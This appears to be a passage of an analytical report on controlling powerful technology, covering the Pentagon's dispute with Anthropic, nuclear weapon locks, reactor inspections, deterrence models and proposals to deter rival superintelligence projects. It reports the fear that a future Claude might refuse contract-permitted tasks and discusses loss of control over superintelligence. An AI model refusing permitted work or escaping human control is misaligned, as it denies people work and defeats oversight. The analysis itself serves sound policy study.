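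The Pentagon also described the problem as a lack of control. A memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic, by contrast, was worried that Claude might not do what its operators intended.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for Michael's fear. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see how the military uses it, change it or shut it down, and Anthropic's usage policy is only a contractual promise. In August 2026 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

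On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that a well-meaning supplier could still be a risk.

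The two courts were considering different points in time. Anthropic can't change a model the military already has, but it trains the next one. The training that makes Claude more controllable for Anthropic can make it less controllable for a general who wants something else, so a buyer may reject a model because its maker has too much control over it.

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military within hours of the break. The dispute reduced the military's use of Claude, but it is much less clear that it reduced the military's use of AI overall.

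The appeal was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government urged the court not to. Meanwhile, Hegseth had proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, the officials in charge of the project set deadlines for working out the details, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

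## Did locks and inspections spread nuclear weapons and nuclear technology?

In the 1950s the United States provided NATO allies with aircraft and missiles and stationed American nuclear warheads nearby. It wanted to keep control of what it supplied, as the Pentagon later feared Anthropic would with AI models the military was using. American law required the United States to keep possession of the warheads. It later developed locks for them, which may have made it easier to leave them abroad. Inspections may similarly have made it easier to export reactors, which can bring a country closer to building a bomb.

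### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. These requirements conflict. If soldiers keep a bomb in pieces in a guarded vault, nobody is likely to misuse it, but an enemy may destroy it before they can assemble it. If they hang it under an aircraft on the runway, it will be ready in minutes, but a pilot could also use it without orders.

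A permissive action link is a lock that serves the "never" requirement by blocking a circuit a nuclear weapon needs in order to arm. To open an early version, two people connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code. Each person knew only two of the digits. The lock then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open. A soldier guarding the bomb or a thief who stole it could therefore have the weapon without being able to set it off.

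The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) says that locks on nuclear weapons guard against allies, enemy countries, terrorists and disobedient American troops, and that allies were the original reason for them. Designers want the locks to be extremely hard to bypass.

A lock can interfere with the "always" requirement if it jams or if the code doesn't arrive.

### How the locks came to Europe

In late 1960 members of a congressional committee visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. For weapons that did not have to be ready as quickly, American custodians could hold back a vital part, such as an arming plug, until the order came. This method was too slow for allied aircraft that had to be ready to take off within 15 minutes, and impractical for the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey.

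Representative Chet Holifield called American custody of the weapons "fictional" when he wrote to President Kennedy for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961). At a later meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he said he had worried about spies, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable country. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could open.

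Military leaders opposed putting locks on nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier. Officials also changed the device's name from "prohibited action link" to "permissive action link" to make it sound less restrictive.

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his order, known as NSAM 160, and a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible purposes for the locks, from easiest to hardest: stopping a single deranged person, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought the available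 locks would help a lot against a deranged person and would deter unauthorized use by troops, but could not fully ensure that a seized weapon would be useless.

Wiesner also gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest would cover only the Jupiters and allied aircraft on alert, cost $2.9 million and be finished by June 1963. Kennedy chose the most extensive, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

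The order did not settle how strict the control would be, since either a distant headquarters or the American officer beside the weapon could hold the code. Wiesner pointed out that if the officer had the code, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before. Commanders already had orders not to fire without authority from the American commander in Europe, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of notes by the National Security Archive. A lock would enforce those orders only on people without the code.

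That September, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee that locks were useful in some places. But he feared that a nuclear explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut communications, leaving American troops with weapons they couldn't use. Holifield shared some of this concern. His group had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The committee that had proposed the locks now also objected to putting them on American ships, where no ally could get at the weapons.

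The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) nonetheless made the locks one of the administration's most urgent projects. Officials had hoped to fit them to the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry could fire, but OpEdNews reports that the locks were too heavy.

### Did the locks keep weapons in Europe?

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, he largely stopped sending more warheads for allied forces. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says that he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted deliveries until plans to install the locks were under way. This suggests that the prospect of locks helped restart deliveries.

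*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May at which Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said that about 500 warheads had been in place before the halt and that there would be roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy had ordered officials to give top priority to the locks. But when Holifield asked, Gilpatric confirmed that deliveries would go ahead before the locks were installed.

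Gilpatric defended the deliveries mainly on other grounds. He said the United States had to honour the commitment implied by selling its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads, and that the allies faced Soviet troops who had nuclear weapons. The documents therefore suggest that studies of the problem and a promise of locks made it easier to resume deliveries, but they don't show that Kennedy would have kept the warheads in the United States without locks.

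The number of warheads was due to rise to about 3.2 times its earlier level. If each had the same chance of unauthorized use, a lock would have to cut that chance by about 68% to keep the total risk from rising. Under Wiesner's schedule, the locks could take two years to arrive, and until then most of the extra warheads would add risk without this protection.

Senator Henry Jackson said at the briefing that sending the warheads was "not dispersal but rather proliferation". Bundy feared that without them, NATO might break up into countries with their own nuclear forces. If he was right, American warheads in Europe meant wider deployment but fewer independent nuclear powers. France had already tested its own bomb in 1960, so the arrangement did not satisfy every ally. West Germany never built one, but it had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

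Governments did not always require locks on their own forces' weapons. American missile submarines went without comparable coded locks for decades, and Britain used a simple key to arm some of its air-dropped bombs until 1998. This suggests that locks mattered most to decisions about deploying weapons where foreigners might gain access to them.

A failed coup in Turkey in 2016 is a better example of locks helping to keep weapons abroad. During the coup, the authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik air base, where outside analysts believed the United States stored about 50 nuclear bombs. Because of the locks, someone who seized the base could not simply have used the bombs, and analysts think at least some of them stayed there. American officials rarely discuss such weapons, so it's hard to know how much the locks affected the decision to keep them in Turkey.

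### Should anyone help a new nuclear state?

The United States could decide how to lock its weapons in Europe, but it has less influence over a country that builds its own bomb. Feaver and Niou (1996) argue in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that denying countries nuclear materials makes those that go ahead anyway more likely to build unsafe arsenals. They model the American response as a game in which the United States can condemn the new nuclear state and try to make it disarm, strike its weapons, or help make them safer.

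A simple example shows how assistance can backfire. Suppose a bomb is worth 4 to a government. If the United States condemns the bomb, the government loses 2 from sanctions and expects to lose 3 from accidents and theft. If the United States assists the government, there are no sanctions and the expected loss from accidents and theft is 1. The United States loses 5 if the bomb exists, plus another 4 from accidents and theft without assistance or 1 with it. If it strikes, it starts a war and loses 12 in total.

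| American response | Result for the new nuclear state | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn | 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 | −5 − 4 = −9 |
| Strike | −5 | −12 |
| Assist | 4 − 1 = 3 | −5 − 1 = −6 |

Once the bomb exists, the United States does best by assisting. A government that expects this will build the bomb, since it gains 3. If it expected condemnation instead, it would not build, and both countries would get 0. The United States would therefore like to promise never to assist, but it would have a reason to break that promise once the bomb was built.

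Some governments will build a bomb even if condemned. If a bomb is worth 8 to them, they still gain 3 under condemnation, and refusing to help makes the result more dangerous. Suppose the United States can't tell these governments from the ones condemnation would deter, and they make up a share q of the total. If it commits to condemnation, it loses 9q on average. If governments know it will assist, both kinds build and it always loses 6. Assistance is therefore better only if q is above two thirds.

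The best policy would be to help determined governments without encouraging anyone else. That is hard because other governments can see how the United States treated earlier cases. Secret help might discourage imitation, but it would leave everyone else unsure whether the weapons were safe.

*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compared policies against proliferation from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting commitments to cooperate worked best at getting states to abandon their nuclear programmes. Coercion was the most likely to backfire by speeding a programme up. In the example, a promise of lasting cooperation would reward the government for giving up its bomb, but a promise of locks would make having one more attractive by helping the government keep it safely.

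### When rivals share safety technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States helped other nuclear powers. He argues that political willingness isn't enough, because complicated technology is harder to share. A country can share a simple idea in a speech, but to share a complicated system, engineers may have to work together closely enough to learn things that aren't in any manual. Each side may then learn about the other's weapons.

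American officials described permissive action links publicly in 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. They could explain the purpose and basic principle without handing over a design. After the Cold War, American and Russian laboratories worked together much more closely, and the United States paid for better protection of Russian weapons and nuclear material. Trust between the scientists made it easier to share practical knowledge.

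The United States was more guarded with China and Pakistan. In the 1990s it refused a Chinese request for lock technology, partly because officials feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it spent almost $100 million on nuclear security in Pakistan, according to a 2007 *New York Times* report, but did not share the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

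The help came after Russia and Pakistan already had nuclear weapons, so it could not have caused their original decisions to build them. It might still have affected how many weapons they kept or what other governments expected, but Ding studied too few cases to estimate the size of any such effects.

### Inspections and the export of reactors

Civil exports reached many more countries than weapon locks did. After the Second World War, American law kept nearly all nuclear technology secret. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing it for peaceful uses, a policy called Atoms for Peace. A 1954 law let the United States export reactors and fuel to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civil nuclear technology and check that it stayed civil.

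Nuclear safeguards are checks on a country's nuclear material. The country keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements. Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras. Safeguards can alert other governments in time to respond if a government takes the material, but they can't physically stop it from doing so.

Inspections work better at power stations than at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors can count the fuel rods at a power station, but the material at an extraction plant is in solutions and powders, so they have to estimate how much there is. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or enough for about ten bombs.

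Safeguards helped American politicians defend nuclear exports by saying that someone would monitor their use. But reactor companies also wanted customers, and the United States and the Soviet Union both used nuclear aid to win friends. Some suppliers asked for very little control. In the 1950s, Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but neither supplier required inspections. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion that it called peaceful.

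Suppliers then became stricter, but inspectors still missed a secret Iraqi programme in the 1980s, largely because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA sought broader inspection powers.

### Did civil help lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to get a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. In his data, countries with at least one agreement were about six times as likely to start a weapons programme as countries with none.

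An event can become six times as likely and still be rare. A country with a 0.1% chance of starting a weapons programme each year has about a 3% chance of starting one over thirty years, and raising the yearly chance to 0.6% raises the thirty-year chance to about 17%. Even if the help caused the entire difference, most countries that received it would still never try to build a bomb.

Civil nuclear help may not have caused the spread of weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor. Fuhrmann tried to account for differences such as military threats and wealth, but nobody can measure a government's secret intentions well. He also studied the histories of India and South Africa, where civil help trained scientists and gave them experience they later used for weapons. This supports a causal link in those two countries but doesn't show how common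 such links were.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Using data from 1954 to 2000, he found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. By his count, only five countries began to pursue a bomb while they had such a programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.

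Miller agrees that nuclear energy makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that it also attracts attention from other governments, which may discover a weapons programme sooner, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. For example, in the 1970s the United States threatened its nuclear energy cooperation and wider alliance with South Korea, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

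The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, which may cover training or a small research reactor, while Miller looked at energy programmes, which usually involve power stations and foreign suppliers. A country that buys one research reactor gets useful knowledge but doesn't depend on imported fuel for its electricity, so a supplier has less power over it.

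Both studies also cover few weapons programmes, so reclassifying one or two countries could noticeably change the results. Fuhrmann makes a good case that civil nuclear help can add to a country's temptation to build a bomb, though Miller gives good reason to doubt that power stations usually lead to one.

### The effect of the treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, all members agreed to cooperate on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that the treaty grew from 57 members at the end of 1970 to 191, and that most observers give it the main credit for halting the spread of nuclear weapons. They also list failures, including secret programmes in Iraq and Iran and North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty.

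Membership alone proves little, because countries that don't want a bomb have less reason to refuse to sign. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each country was to make such commitments, then compared members with non-members that had been similarly likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and the result held when they varied the method. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, although a government's willingness to sign other agreements may be a poor guide to its secret plans.

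If countries join the treaty to get civil nuclear help, judging the help separately from the treaty gives the wrong answer about their combined effect. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of seeking a bomb. Civil help doubles this to 8%, but the country must also join the treaty, which cuts the chance by three quarters, to 2%. A study would correctly find that help raises the risk for members and non-members alike, even though the help and the treaty together would have halved it.

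That depends on whether help brings countries into the treaty. Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), cites research that found help had persuaded some countries to join, particularly after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, when most major suppliers began to require membership of nonproliferation agreements. It also notes that Fuhrmann's 2009 study itself found that joining the NPT reduced the chance of starting a weapons programme.

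### A pact between a leader and a laggard

Stafford and Trager model the bargain as a game between two states, one ahead of the other. They designed the model for a race to build transformative AI and use the NPT as a historical case.

In each round a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery, which is worth 0.9 a round if only that state has it, or 0.45 to each state if both do. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states, and each state doing research adds 0.25 a round to the expected harm to each side. Each new discovery by the state in front has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. After that, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4 each round.

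Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it shares one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The laggard's knowledge grows on average as fast as if it were doing its own research, without the cost, and only one state causes accidents. In return, the laggard gives up the breakthrough.

The leader is tempted to stop sharing. By keeping one discovery to itself it gains 0.45 in every later round. If a benefit in the next round counts for 0.95 of one now, this is worth

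0.45 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 8.6

A leader far in front would lose only about 2.7 to extra accidents in the race that follows, so it would break the pact if it were certain to win. A rough calculation with these numbers suggests that it will keep sharing only if a race would give it at least a 14% chance of losing the breakthrough.

Both sides therefore accept the pact only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has a good enough chance of winning to prefer a race. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. When discoveries are worth less or accidents do more harm, a very large gap can also prevent a race, because the laggard either gives up or accepts a deal.

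Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader never shares, whatever the size of the gap. By the same rough calculation, sharing would be worthwhile only if the leader had at least about a 36% chance of losing the breakthrough.

Sharing knowledge with the laggard can sometimes keep it out of the race when paying it would fail. If the leader pays money, it keeps pulling ahead until the laggard has no hope of catching up, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

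Fuhrmann's findings show the danger of using the same method with nuclear technology. Knowledge that lets a country threaten to build a bomb also lets it build one. Stafford and Trager accept this, but expect most countries to value keeping their access to civil technology more than having a weapon. They cite an estimate that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, while only nine have them.

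The history of the NPT partly fits the model. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, several of which could have built one within a few years, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The superpowers then accepted additions that protected civil programmes and promised an exchange of equipment and knowledge. But some countries also received security guarantees, so civil technology was only part of what they got. One historian whom Stafford and Trager cite denies that the treaty traded civil technology for a promise not to build weapons, because the United States hadn't committed to helping signatories and did help some countries that didn't sign.

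The model also differs from the nuclear case because the leading states already had the bomb when they negotiated the treaty. It leaves out spending on safety, so it can't show whether a state would do more research if the research became safer.

Inspections make the pact easier to keep, but Stafford and Trager find that it can sometimes work without them. In one version of their model, the laggard can do research in secret. It may still choose not to if the breakthrough is probably many rounds away, or if accidents are likely or damaging, since an accident would also reveal the cheating. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader has to share something at fixed intervals. An honest leader with a long run of bad luck may have nothing new to share, and the laggard will then restart the race because it can't tell bad luck from cheating.

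## Do controllable weapons deter better, or get used more readily?

Kennedy put locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody could use them without the president's order. Yet some strategists think the risk of a war that nobody ordered can help deter an enemy. Deterrence works by making an enemy expect to lose more than he would gain by attacking. He has to believe that the government threatening him would follow through if he attacked, and that it would leave him alone if he didn't. Control over weapons supports the second belief but can weaken the first, because a government in full control can always decide not to fire, and has a strong reason not to if firing would mean its own destruction.

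### Threats that leave something to chance

Suppose country B is thinking of seizing an island from country A. The island is worth 20 to A and 10 to B, and an all-out nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. If A threatens to start that war deliberately, B won't believe it, because A would lose 1,000 to save 20. But A can put its forces on alert and send ships to the island. That creates, say, a 1.5% chance that a collision or a false alarm leads to a war neither side chose. The expected cost to each side is

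0.015 × 1,000 = 15

A will accept this to save 20, but B won't accept it to gain 10, so B stays away. Schelling (1980) called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

In this example, the threat works if the risk is between 1% and 2%. If the risk is lower, B takes the island, and if it is higher, A would rather lose the island. Suppose A improves its control over its forces, so that the same alert carries a risk of only 0.5%. B then expects to lose only 5, so it seizes the island. To deter B again, A would have to do something more than twice as dangerous. If A had perfect control, no alert would deter B.

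A still needs enough control to keep the risk within a narrow range and end it as soon as B withdraws. Otherwise, B gains nothing by withdrawing. The method also favours whoever cares more about the island, who may not be the defender. Small risks also add up. If fifty crises each carried a 1.5% risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be about 53%.

The idea still has supporters. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, recommends it for Taiwan, where doubts about American resolve may weaken an ordinary threat to fight China.

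### When a small war looks safe

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the stability-instability paradox. The more confident two states are that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, the safer it becomes for either to start a small one. In the island example, this makes all-out war more likely. A's safer alert lets B make an attack that the riskier alert deterred, and that attack carries a 0.5% chance of all-out war.

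India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani troops had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to drive them out but did not cross the line. This looks like Snyder's paradox, but the political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues that Pakistan, the weaker side in a conventional war, was bold because escalation was possible. If nuclear war had been out of the question, India could have used its larger army freely. On his account, Pakistan was making Schelling's kind of threat, and better control over escalation would have made it more cautious.

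Statistical studies disagree too. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states and found that two nuclear powers were far less likely than other pairs to fight a war, but more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in 2015 and found neither difference statistically significant. They pointed out that the earlier results implied that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. A standard regression can produce such a figure when the data contain no wars between nuclear powers. There have been so few nuclear pairs that the results depend heavily on whether Kargil is counted as a war. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, apparently because states pursue wider interests once they have the bomb.

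### Low-yield warheads

A smaller nuclear warhead gives its owner more control over the amount of destruction. The American W76-2, a submarine warhead, has an estimated yield of 5 kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's, compared with about 90 for the usual version. According to Naval Technology, the United States made as many as 50 W76-2s by modifying existing warheads, and reportedly first deployed them on the USS *Tennessee* in late 2019.

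Supporters wanted the warhead because of Russia's many smaller nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum argues that Russia and China have sought the ability to threaten limited nuclear use in a crisis. If the United States could reply only with a huge explosion, they might expect it not to reply at all. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, therefore said low-yield options would "raise the nuclear threshold", meaning they would make nuclear use less likely.

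Critics replied that a low-yield warhead deters better only because a president is more likely to use it. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* calls this paradoxical for weapons whose purpose is to go unused. Federation of American Scientists' *US Deploys New Low-Yield Nuclear Submarine Warhead* also finds it odd that U.S. officials said Russia's small weapons made nuclear war more likely while America's made it less likely. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Deploys Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the deployment shows that Washington accepts the possibility of fighting and winning a limited nuclear war.

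Both sides can be right, because a weapon that is more likely to be used can also deter better. Suppose a small nuclear strike would be worth 10 units to Russia. If the United States had only large warheads, there might be a 0.5% chance that it would reply, and Russia would lose 1,000 units if it did. If the United States also had a small warhead, the chance of a reply might be 60%, and Russia would lose 40 units. Russia's expected loss rises from 5 to 24, which is more than the 10 it would gain, so the small warhead deters a strike that the large ones don't.

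Deterrence sometimes fails, however. Say the small warhead cuts the chance of a Russian strike from 10% to 1%.

| | Large warheads only | With a small warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Russian strike | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of an American reply if Russia strikes | 0.5% | 60% |
| Overall chance of an American reply | 0.05% | 0.6% |

Russian strikes become ten times rarer and American ones twelve times more common. If a large reply always leads to all-out war, the small warhead increases that risk once more than about one in twelve small replies escalates. The Union of Concerned Scientists fears that small replies might escalate because a missile carrying a W76-2 looks exactly like one carrying a large warhead, so the enemy would have to decide how to respond before knowing which was coming.

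As a candidate in 2019, Joe Biden called the warhead a bad idea that would make the United States more inclined to use nuclear weapons, but he kept it as president. Nobody has fired one, so we can't tell from experience whose estimate of escalation is better.

Precision raises a separate problem, because accurate weapons may be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before he can reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal comparison of nuclear standoffs and AI races, gives the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

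V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the loss from nuclear war if it doesn't, and I is the loss from making the attempt. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a strike with a 10% chance of success makes sense only for a prize above 9,100. At 90%, a prize of about 122 is enough. A state that fears such a strike may put its weapons on higher alert, which makes an accident more likely.

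### What surveys show about nuclear use

Leaders may also hold back from using nuclear weapons because they or their voters find them abhorrent. If the abhorrence comes from the number of deaths, smaller and more precise weapons should weaken it. Researchers have tested this by describing an imaginary strike to members of the public and varying the details.

In a 2013 study, Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about destroying an al-Qaeda laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons, and varied how likely each was to work. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) reported results from an early version. Relatively few people preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally effective, but a small majority did when it had a 90% chance of success and the conventional strike had a 70% chance. Most of those who still chose the conventional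 strike said they did so because they feared setting a precedent, not because they thought nuclear weapons were immoral.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that 22.7% of Americans in a 1945 poll wished Truman had quickly used many more atomic bombs on Japan, compared with 2.9% in 2015. But when Sagan and Valentino presented a similar choice in a hypothetical war with Iran, a majority backed a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers.

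A newer experiment found much more reluctance. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person compared ten pairs of strikes. The researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success (95% or 65%) and the death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"), so they could separate the effect of the weapon from that of the damage.

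People chose nuclear strikes only 32.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than the alternative, 76% chose the alternative. The death toll had the strongest influence on support, but people disliked nuclear weapons even when the stated damage was the same. These results suggest that the public would object less to a smaller warhead, but would still object somewhat because it is nuclear.

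The experiments differ in design as well as results. Al-Qaeda and Iran could not reply with nuclear weapons, while China and Russia could, and Allison and colleagues note that support tends to be lower against nuclear-armed opponents. Allison and colleagues also offered a wider choice of weapons and drew their respondents from an online panel that does not fully represent the country. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on experiments with variants of the Iran scenario since 2019, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear use and that much depends on context and personality.

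Presidents, not survey respondents, decide whether to fire, and they also have to consider allies. Schwartz (2024) quotes a secret 1950 American policy paper, which predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war but that many more people abroad would doubt it was just.

### Deterring a rival's AI project

A state can also use threats to stop a rival from building a technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this to happen with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

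They argue that if only one country had a superintelligent system, it might quickly produce weapons that defeat every rival, and could even make other countries' nuclear forces useless. Rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully. The country might also lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore be in danger whether or not the developers succeeded in controlling the system.

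Rivals can also try to stop a state from building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect, and depends on fragile supply chains. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and keep physical attacks as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none should make an open bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the stalemate will allow time for a safer arrangement.

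For this to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing and know what would provoke them. The main red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human researchers involved. They recommend talks about the limits and inspections of data centres to check that everyone keeps to them.

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress. He also argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit, since American generals have never said precisely how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear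 response. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attack on a power grid is obvious once it happens, whereas the decisive step in AI research could happen quietly inside a company.

Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause a premature attack, but say the same risk exists in any race for superintelligence, with or without their scheme. Their reply supports the proposal to set up inspections more than the prediction that deterrence will hold without them.

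Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their scheme relies on acting first, not on retaliating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains that retaliation would be useless because a country that has lost the race could no longer hurt the winner. But a scheme that relies on acting first lacks much of what kept the Cold War stable, when each side could safely wait as long as its weapons would survive an attack.

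Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues raise another objection. They argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well go ahead. Suppose a project costs 10 and would bring 100 if it survived. Going ahead is worthwhile if the project has more than a 10% chance of surviving, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If successful sabotage also inflicted a further loss of 50, a success rate above 60% would be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state that carries on will have to spend money on protection and may choose less dangerous methods, so the threat of sabotage still slows it down.

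*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that if AI projects become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals will be able to threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. A government that follows this advice gives up some control over its most valuable technology, and the weaker security may also help criminals steal it.

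American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, on what the United States should do if China is first to build AI that matches human intelligence. Stokes suggests trying sabotage, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls physical attacks the most dangerous option. TechRadar adds that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres. Those strikes confirm that data centres are vulnerable, but they happened during a war, so they are weak evidence of whether a threat would deter anyone in peacetime.

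### Who would fear a controllable superintelligence?

Better control over AI changes the builder's incentives much more than the rival's. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence gains 100 if it keeps control and loses 100 if it doesn't. A rival loses 80 if the builder keeps control and dominates the rival, and 100 if the builder loses control.

| Chance of losing control | Expected result for the builder | Expected result for the rival |
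|---|---|---|
| 90% | −80 | −98 |
| 50% | 0 | −90 |
| 10% | +80 | −82 |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest can favour a moratorium if both countries think control is very unlikely, so the builder hardly needs a threat to make it stop. The threat of sabotage still matters if one government is more optimistic about control than the rest, but it has to work before the system exists. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that anyone could deter an AI outside human control, because it may not share the incentives that make threats work on people.

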